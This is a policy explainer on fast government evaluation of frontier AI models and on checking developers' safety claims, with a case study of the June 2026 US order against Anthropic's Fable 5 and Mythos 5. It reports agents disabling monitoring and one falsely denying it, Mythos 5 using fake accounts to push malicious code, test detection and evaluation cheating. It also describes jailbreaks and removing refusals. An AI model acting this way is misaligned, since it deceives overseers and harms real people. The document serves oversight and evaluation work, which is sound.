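Suppose that an unfamiliar company posts the weights of a large model at 6 pm on a Friday. It is the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Like K3, whose format NVIDIA lists, it stores its weights in four bits each. The download is therefore about 1.4 terabytes, which takes three hours on a one-gigabit line or twenty minutes on a ten-gigabit one. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory, so the testers need at least two such servers working together. The minister wants to know whether the model makes it much easier for amateurs to attack hospitals or produce a pathogen. (The test results that follow are invented.)

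By midnight, six hours in, the model is running on government servers and has matched one of the developer's published scores. It has refused 26 of 30 openly malicious requests, but an engineer has started removing the refusals, since anyone planning misuse will do the same. The testers have not yet measured its hacking ability, but they can estimate it from other models. In July 2026 UK AISI found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In their midnight note, the testers can therefore report that the model works as advertised, that its refusals offer little protection, and that it is probably about as good at hacking as the closed models of half a year ago. They should add that this last point is a guess based on other models' records.

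By Saturday evening, 24 hours in, the automated tests have finished on both the original and the stripped version. The model has made more partial progress on exploits than any earlier open-weight model but has completed none of the 41. Two biologists have read its answers to a dozen questions and found them detailed, but three contained a serious mistake. The testers can now tell the minister, with moderate confidence, how the model compares with known models at hacking. On biology, they should report only that the expert review has started.

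By Monday evening, at 72 hours, the model has made ten attempts on a range like The Last Ones. It appeared to succeed twice, but an expert who read the logs found that one success relied on a fault in the simulation. The biologists have compared its answers with those of an older open-weight model, without knowing which was which, and preferred the new model's. Over the weekend, engineers gave the stripped version some extra training on hacking problems, and it then completed two of the 41 exploits it had failed on Saturday.

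In the third note, the testers can report that the model sometimes takes over a small, poorly defended network by itself, that a little extra training makes it more dangerous, and that its biology advice is better than what people could download a week ago. They still don't know whether it could take over a well-defended network, whether a beginner could follow the biology advice, or what a skilled team could get it to do in a month.

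Testers can confirm that a model is dangerous faster than they can become confident that it is safe. One confirmed takeover at hour ten establishes that the model can do it, even if later attempts fail. If time is short, testers should therefore start with the most worrying ability and the stripped version, and leave the general benchmarks until later.

Officials should also word their findings carefully. After preliminary tests of its then-unreleased Astra model, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level of hacking ability. A minister could read that as an alarm or as routine caution. A note to a minister should give the testers' estimate of the probability that the model has reached that level and name the result that would change their minds.

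### What a run of failures is worth

Kimi K3 attempted 41 exploits and completed none, whereas the strongest models completed 20 on average. K3 may still be able to complete some exploits, and a simple calculation can put a likely upper limit on its success rate.

Suppose that each attempt has the same chance p of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is down to 5%:

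(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. After K3's 41 failures, it could be as high as about 7%. With only ten failures, the approximation gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

An attacker who makes 300 attempts at a 1% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At $50 each, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy, those attempts would come to $15,000.

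Small samples also make it hard to compare models. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in April, and its newer version did so in six of ten in May. If the two versions were equally good, chance could produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

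The bound covers only attempts like the ones the testers made, so they can infer little from it about a cleverer attacker. Three hundred failures with one prompt, one set of tools and one budget put an upper bound on the success rate of that combination only. An attacker who retrains the model, or finds a better way to divide up the task, may succeed on the first try. For example, public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers to hacking requests less detailed, but in February 2026 UK AISI had introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Repeating the public jailbreaks would not have shown CAISI whether the automated technique would work.

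The choice of task also limits how widely the bound applies. All 41 exploits targeted the same piece of browser software. K3 completed none of them, but in one of ten attempts it took over The Last Ones, a badly defended network, which takes less skill than completing the exploits.

### Where quick tests go wrong

The most likely mistake in a hurried evaluation is to underrate the model through weak elicitation. UK AISI has shown that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability, and even how fast the best models appear to be improving. Testers can run a few tasks at two or three limits, and if the score is still climbing at the highest one, they should report it as a minimum. UK AISI's free tool optstop helps free up computing power for these longer runs by ending tests whose results have settled. A second team could also spend a day trying to beat the first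 team's score.

Small gaps between models' scores are also suspect. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench on 8 July, but its joint report with the British two weeks later listed the score as 24%.

A model can also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In April 2026 UK AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified the institute by name and worked out the identity of one of its human operators. In July the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and deliberately holding back makes it look less capable, so testers can't assume that their results are always too high or always too low.

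That same month, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access, which was normal for the institute's hacking tests at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, XenoSpectrum reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

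UK AISI researchers later recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested. If they still disagreed in late October, a duty team is unlikely to settle such a question over a weekend.

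Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows it believed it was in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the logs show the same belief. Someone has to read the logs in both cases, and UK AISI has released a tool called Transect to make that easier.

The July incident also reduced Britain's testing capacity. UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and resumed most of its work only around 1 October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, begun to monitor runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the tests. If a dangerous model had appeared in September, ministers would have had to end the pause early or rely on another country's testers. A second test environment with no internet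 connection would be a sensible precaution.

A high score on a public benchmark carries little information once most models score near the top or the questions have leaked into training data. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 42% and 80%. Similarly, DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked level with models about two months old on the benchmarks the company chose to report, but CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did worst.

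Even a good benchmark can become too easy within months. Mythos Preview led CAISI's July comparison on ExploitBench with 57%. OpenAI later reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra, possibly with a different set-up, so the test can no longer show whether a newer model is stronger. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports perfect scores on simple network attacks, but about 52% on avoiding detection. Testers need private tests in reserve, including some that no current model can pass.

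UK AISI expected the cybersecurity test Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and then GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. Anyone forecasting from the older model's result would have expected little or no success from the newer one. UK AISI had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and according to Thesis9 a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These are reasons not to overstate the result, but they don't explain the gap between the two models.

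Recording partial progress gives some warning of a jump like this. Before Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through, which would not have shown up in a count of completed runs. Testers should also repeat the tests for each new version, since the result on Cooling Tower changed within a month.

Earlier testing would help most. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), guidance for frontier developers that UK AISI published on 12 October, argued that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices companies and governments use to manage risk, especially because risks now emerge while a model is still in development. An evaluation that begins on release day is too late for a model like the one that led the Hugging Face attack. The institute wants to work out better practices with developers and other governments,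 and these might later become technical standards. Work on shared methods has already begun. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first joint guidance from a network of ten testing bodies, including the British and American ones. But UK AISI is not trying to make its October recommendations compulsory, so developers still decide how early its testers see a model.

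## How can officials check what a developer tells them?

In the first hours of an emergency, the developer has the model, the logs and the engineers who understand both, and it has a large financial stake in what officials conclude. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). An official who wanted to know what those scientists had asked Claude, or how far they had got, would have had to ask Anthropic.

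Most of what a developer says in its own defence is one of four claims: the model can't do this, our safeguards stop it, other models can do it too, or the incident is over. Officials need different evidence to check each claim, and that evidence determines what access they should ask for.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it | Access the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't do this | Failures in well-resourced tests without safeguards, judged against a pass mark set in advance | One confirmed success | The model with its filters off, and the developer's test records |
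| Our safeguards stop it | Failed attacks by outsiders, plus records showing that the filters cover all users | A working jailbreak, or a group of users whose requests bypass the filters | An ordinary account for the attacks; logs and settings for the coverage |
| Other models can do it too | The named models complete the same tasks with the same tools and budget | They fail, or need much more expert help | Both models |
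| The incident is over | A full list of copies, machines and passwords that matches records held by others | A copy still running, a stolen password that still works, or a gap in the logs | Logs, staff interviews, and records from cloud companies and victims |

### "The model can't do this"

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model was at CB-1 but below CB-2.

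Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of CB-2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the evidence two days later in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He writes that Anthropic had teams work with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders then scored the teams' reports. No report has so far received more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and computational analysis but often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

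Other results from the same exercise were less reassuring. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other scenario, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the threshold, but he complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed it. He also doubted that this kind of exercise would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. He rejected Anthropic's decision on a separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so he was not simply deferring to the company.

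Officials who heard this claim in an emergency could act on both criticisms. They could ask which result would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether anyone wrote that down before the test. If nobody did, they should set their own pass mark before looking at the scores. They should also ask which version of the threshold the company applied, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy.

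The raw material is also worth checking. The teams reported significant trouble with the software around the model, and if that trouble held them back, the low feasibility scores understate what the model can do. The figures for time saved are based on opinions about how the work would have gone without the model. Comparing the results with those of a second group that attempted the same task unaided would measure the difference directly, but this would be hard to do over a weekend. Officials should also ask for any signs that the model recognised it was being tested. Transformer, an AI news publication, reports that GPT-6 Astra can do this.

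### "Our safeguards stop it"

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI supported its claim by repeating jailbreaks from earlier testing and running new automated attacks. Such tests can show that a company has fixed the vulnerabilities it knows about. One working jailbreak found by an outsider can refute the claim, though people may disagree about how serious a jailbreak is, as they did over Fable 5 in June 2026 (discussed in the next section).

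A safeguard can also fail because nobody switched it on. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers, the filters that block dangerous biology requests, had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. Contractors are less worrying than anonymous members of the public because the company can usually identify them. But a government tester with an ordinary customer account could have attacked the filters for days, found them sound, and missed the gap. To find it, officials would have needed the settings for each group of users or a sample of logs from each.

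Safeguards also change over time. In August, Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they were stopping too much harmless work. The filters still blocked riskier subjects such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A jailbreak test from July is therefore weak evidence about the product customers were using in September.

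Officials may not be able to tell from a model's name which safeguards apply. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A developer's claim that "our safeguards stop it" might be true of Fable but irrelevant if someone had stolen an approved organisation's password. Officials should ask for the claim in writing, with the model version, the date and the users it covers.

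### "Other models can do it too"

This is the easiest claim to test, because testers need only access to the model. They give the same tasks to the model in question and to the models the developer names, with the same tools and budget. Testers should choose the tasks themselves, because the choice can change the result. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro looked about six months more advanced than it did in CAISI's tests.

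The choice of comparison matters just as much. A developer might say that its new model is no more dangerous than its previous one, or than a rival's model that only vetted customers can use. Neither comparison shows a minister what a criminal could already do for free. Testers need to use the best open-weight model, with its refusals removed, as the baseline for that.

If the claim holds up, withdrawing the model would achieve less than the minister hoped, but the danger would still exist, and officials would have two or more models to worry about. Proof of the claim would be a good reason not to single out the developer, but it would not justify doing nothing.

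### "The incident is over"

In October 2026, OpenAI described two agents that had weakened the company's safety monitoring during internal coding work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). On 3 October, an agent working on a repair disabled automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the history of Slack, a workplace chat service, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts too.

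OpenAI discovered the other case on 6 October. An agent migrating a program removed the program's connection to the monitoring system so that the result would match a reference version. It then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring before they weakened it. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. It did not count the incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

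Even if the incidents did little harm, they undermine two kinds of evidence that a developer would naturally offer in an emergency. One is a lack of alerts, which could mean that nothing is happening or that an agent has turned the alerts off. The other is the agent's own report of its work. If the agent falsely denied doing something, a busy engineer could easily believe it and pass the denial to a manager, who would pass it in good faith to a ministry.

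Officials can ask for records that the agent could not alter. A program's change history should show when the monitoring connection disappeared, and a copy of the logs on a separate machine should show what the agent did afterwards. The monitoring may also have had gaps from the start. METR, a research non-profit, found some when it tested the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. Officials should therefore also ask what activity was unmonitored, and for how long.

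A developer may also be unaware of its own incident, as OpenAI initially was in the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). If an official had telephoned OpenAI during those five days, the company would probably have honestly said that it had no such incident. Hugging Face could have said that the attack on its servers was over, but it could not have known whether the agents were still active elsewhere.

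A developer can rarely prove that every copy of an AI agent has stopped. But it can list the machines and accounts that the agent used, say who searched them and when, and identify any it could not search. Officials can compare that list with the victim's logs and the cloud company's bills. They should then ask for a new statement at a fixed time, perhaps every 12 hours, until the searches have found no running copies for several days.

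### How much access to ask for

Officials can begin by questioning the developer, which they can do within minutes. Useful questions have answers that someone else can contradict. For example, officials can ask how many servers the agent's account rented on Tuesday, because the cloud company also has that number. If they ask "Is it contained?", the developer can more easily respond with a general reassurance.

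Within a day of getting access to the model, testers can usually begin to check what it can do and how it compares with others. If the developer runs the model on its own machines, officials also need to know that they are testing the version customers use. Engineers can compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. An official who watches them do this for both the test copy and the copy in service can confirm that the two match.

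Officials need a developer's logs to decide whether an incident has ended. They should first ask the company to preserve the logs, because it may delete old records automatically. Reading the logs can take longer than preserving them, and they may contain the private conversations of millions of customers. Officials could limit the intrusion by searching for particular accounts and dates, on the company's premises and with its tools.

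Staff interviews fill in what the records leave out. An engineer may know that a test failed for a trivial reason, or that a colleague had doubts about a result. Officials should talk to the people who did the work one at a time, without the manager who drafted the public statement present.

None of the four checks normally requires a copy of the model's weights. With a copy, government testers could retrain the model and work without the developer watching, but the copy would be another target for thieves during a crisis. A willing developer can arrange most of the same tests on its own machines. A government would have a better case for demanding the weights if it suspected the developer of deception, or if the developer had to switch off its own systems.

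### Who could do the checking?

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the American government's AI testing centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants government evaluators to work inside AI developers' laboratories. He compares this with chipmaking. Chipmakers can tell that a silicon wafer failed by testing it when it is finished, but they need to measure it at each step to find where the fault arose in time to act. Taylor says he and his colleagues made a mistake in 2023 by not placing evaluators alongside the developers' teams, though they had neither the money nor the access to do so.

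Of the proposals for independent checking, placing evaluators inside developers in advance would help most in the first 48 hours. An evaluator who already had a desk, a login and the right phone numbers could confirm within the first hour which version was running and start reading logs the same evening. An evaluator at OpenAI might have seen Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July and asked about the hacking tests that day.

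However, Taylor has in mind engineers who build tests, and they would need explicit permission to investigate an emergency and report it to the government. People who spend years inside a company may also start to share its views. A government could rotate them, although each newcomer would need time to learn the systems.

California has chosen to rely on private auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. CIO Dive, a technology news site, describes AB 1405 as creating a state registry of AI auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will recognise "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to set out how auditors can apply and how it will choose them. A developer may pay its auditor at market rates,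 but the payment can't depend on the result.

The law does not require developers to hire one of these organisations. Each organisation must report to the state every year on its methods, funding and governance, but not on what it found at a particular company. An earlier draft would have created a commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California Assembly analysis. Elsewhere, Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, which sponsored SB 813.

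SB 813 would give officials almost no extra help in an emergency this year or next. Later, they could use the list to find qualified people at short notice, and an auditor that had recently examined the developer would know its systems. But the law doesn't entitle the state to call in those auditors or see their findings. California would have to arrange that by contract or through another law.

Developers now choose their own outside evaluators, which gives an evaluator a reason not to upset them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, funded partly by a fee on developers that opted in. If the clearinghouse had already assigned an auditor to every large developer, a government would not have to find one and check for conflicts of interest.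 This would save perhaps a day, or much less if the auditor had never visited the company. A developer that had not opted in might have no auditor at all.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), another memo from the federation, proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as outside assessors. The memo is about the government's classified tests of hacking ability, but the idea would suit emergencies too. These centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from developers. A government could probably start using them sooner than it could set up a clearinghouse. Their staff would still be unfamiliar with the developer's systems unless they had practised there beforehand.

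### What developers fear from disclosure

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they hand over. Test records and logs can reveal how a company trained its model, which rivals would like to know. A description of a monitoring system's blind spots would help an attacker, and might help a later AI agent evade the monitor. Companies may also have a less sympathetic reason to keep quiet, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they may hesitate to report harm because it would damage their reputations.

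Confidential disclosure addresses much of this. CSET suggests that one government body receive sensitive information and pass it only to the agencies that need it. It also notes that some newer techniques let outsiders examine a system without exposing private data or trade secrets. In a crisis, two or three officials might read the logs on the developer's premises and leave with only their conclusions. The company would still have to trust the government to keep those conclusions confidential, and a government that leaked them would get less help the next time.

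Publishing the tests themselves is more contentious, because it could show an adversary what to evade. Taylor replies that the algorithms that protect federal computer systems are public, and that people trust them for that reason. The analogy is imperfect, because cryptographers design an algorithm to stay secure after everyone has read it, while a test loses its value once its questions end up in a model's training data. A government could publish its methods and scoring rules but keep the questions secret.

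Outsiders can also misread what they find. They might be alarmed by a log of an agent attacking a hospital if they don't know the hospital was simulated. They could also mistake a real attack for a simulated one, since Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations while often believing they were part of a simulation. The simplest remedy is to show the developer a finding before it reaches the minister and allow an hour or two for a written reply. The minister should then receive both the finding and the reply, and the developer should not be able to delay either.

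Regular outside scrutiny might also make companies less honest with themselves. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, raised this concern in 2024, along with the opposite concern that companies judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would. The first concern is reasonable because Anthropic got an embarrassing headline for disclosing its own failure with its biology filters, and another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to look for such failures. A government can reduce that incentive by being more lenient about faults that a company finds and promptly reports than about faults that it hides. CSET also wants a secure line on which employees can tell the government when a company's actions don't match its commitments. In an emergency, an engineer could use the same line to correct a false claim that a minister had repeated.

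## What did the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models show?

In June 2026 American officials had to judge Anthropic's claims that the safeguards on its newest public model worked, and that a reported way past them gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. The Commerce Department disagreed and ordered the company to cut off foreign users, and Anthropic ended up withdrawing the model from everyone for more than two weeks. According to *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the order was the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

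### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Like their 5.2 successors, they were one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Only a few trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. The public could use Fable 5, which passed certain requests for help with hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

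The government knew the release was coming, according to two people close to Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had given notice several times and officials had not objected. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary pre-release testing on 2 June, but the review process did not exist yet.

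Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5. Its researchers found what they considered a jailbreak, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

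The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and described the reason only as a "national security threat". They also disagree about whether anyone could reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official says the company told them Amodei was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. An agreed emergency contact and a written log of the calls would have settled the dispute.

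The Commerce Department's directive, which arrived at 5:21 pm, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the directive also covered foreigners living there, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 pm, a little over a day after Jassy's call.

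Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The next day, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) had still not approved Fable 5, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

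### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the research at Anthropic's request. She said the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws, as CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported. Fable 5 refused at first, and the researchers then used a manual, multistep process to make it produce scripts for testing whether a repair had worked.

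Moussouris does not think this counts as a jailbreak, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. Anthropic called it a borderline case. The company gave other models the same tasks and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it. TechSpot reported that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, also reviewed the research and found valid results but no unique abilities. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls.

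The day after the order, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said a trusted partner had found a way through the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's hacking abilities. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after Amodei declined. Sacks rejected the idea that a jailbreak letting people operate a cyberweapon could be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic's side says it never refused to fix anything. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened Mythos's full hacking abilities.

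Much of this disagreement arose because Anthropic measured what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5, while officials worried about what the same method might get out of it next. A method that gets past a model's safeguards has still done so even if the information it extracts is easy to find elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* similarly argues that, since Anthropic itself had judged the version without safeguards too risky for the public, a government had reason to worry if people could easily get past Fable's safeguards.

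Testers could have settled much of this by using Amazon's method on tasks that Mythos 5 can complete and weaker models can't, such as the harder exploits in ExploitBench. If Fable 5 completed them, the officials were right to be alarmed. If it refused or passed them to Opus 4.8 every time, its safeguards were still mostly blocking access to Mythos-level abilities. Such automated tests take hours, so a team that started on Thursday night could have had a first result before the directive went out. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the detailed results it published cover only Amazon's original examples.

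The public evidence favors Anthropic. Independent experts who read the research mostly agreed with Anthropic, and nobody has published an example of Fable 5 giving hacking help that other models couldn't. But the other companies may have shown officials something different. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, and its tests don't cover any others.

### Who produced the evidence?

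The public can read conclusions from both sides but very little of the underlying work.

| Evidence | Who produced it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The reported jailbreak | Amazon | Descriptions by Anthropic and outside experts |
| Warnings from at least five other companies | The companies, which officials have not named | Brief accounts from unnamed sources |
| The government's own tests | An agency that officials have not named | An official's statement that they took place |
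| Comparison with weaker models | Anthropic | A summary and the names of the models |
| Tests of the old and new safeguards | CAISI | Its verdict, as reported by Anthropic and an official |

No public account shows whether anyone consulted CAISI before the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, came closest to answering the question at a congressional hearing in July. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation" of the risks and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was CAISI's function. He did not say whether CAISI had done an evaluation before 12 June. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require such a review.

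Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports an official's statement that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the problem needed attention. Those tests could have taken place on Thursday night or the following week. CAISI may also have known the model from earlier work with Anthropic, but its first documented role in the dispute was judging Anthropic's repairs after the shutdown.

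The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Lutnick warned in his letter that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

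A second motive, concern about who was using Mythos 5, would help explain why the order covered that model. Its approved users already had access to the hacking abilities that the jailbreak supposedly unlocked, so a weakness in Fable's safeguards was no reason to cut them off. If officials were worried about who those users were, they needed evidence about customer accounts, and repairing Fable's safeguards would not have addressed the problem.

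### The new classifier

Anthropic's main fix was a new classifier, a type of filter that Fable 5 already had several of. Anthropic had set the existing filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak could get some of these through without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic believed Amazon's method had got only such requests through.

The new classifier blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people. As a hypothetical example, suppose Fable 5 receives 10 million coding requests a day and 1,000 of them use Amazon's method. A classifier that catches 99% of the 1,000 and wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the rest would stop 990 requests that use the method and about 50,000 harmless ones.

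The figure of more than 99% applies to the method in Amazon's report, but an attacker would repeatedly try variations of it. Anthropic monitors for repeated attempts and says the little that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. The user may then get much the same help as before, unless Opus 4.8 refuses. The classifier meaningfully improves security only if Amazon's method could have obtained more from Fable 5 than the report showed, as the administration feared and Anthropic denied.

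CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, an official told Axios, and the company had to make more. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true, because safeguards that are strong overall can still fail against one known method. CAISI's full results would show how it reached its verdict, but officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety.

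### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria, two for what the attacker gains and two for how quickly the jailbreak could cause trouble. Neither side has published scores for the Amazon report, so the scores below are estimates based on what each has said.

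| Criterion | Question | Anthropic's likely score | The administration's likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take the user beyond tools that are already available? | Low: eight other models could reproduce the exploit demonstration | High: it gives access to Mythos's abilities |
| Breadth | For how many offensive tasks does it work? | Low: it finds flaws in supplied code | High: it opens the full range of hacking abilities |
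| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort does an attack take? | Low: it took several manual steps and produced no working attack | Medium or high: the basic request is simple |
| Discoverability | How easily could someone else obtain the method? | Low or medium: a skilled team found it | High: it took Amazon two days at most, and other companies raised concerns too |

Capability gain matters most here, and a test can settle it. Anthropic had already checked other models by the night of the order.

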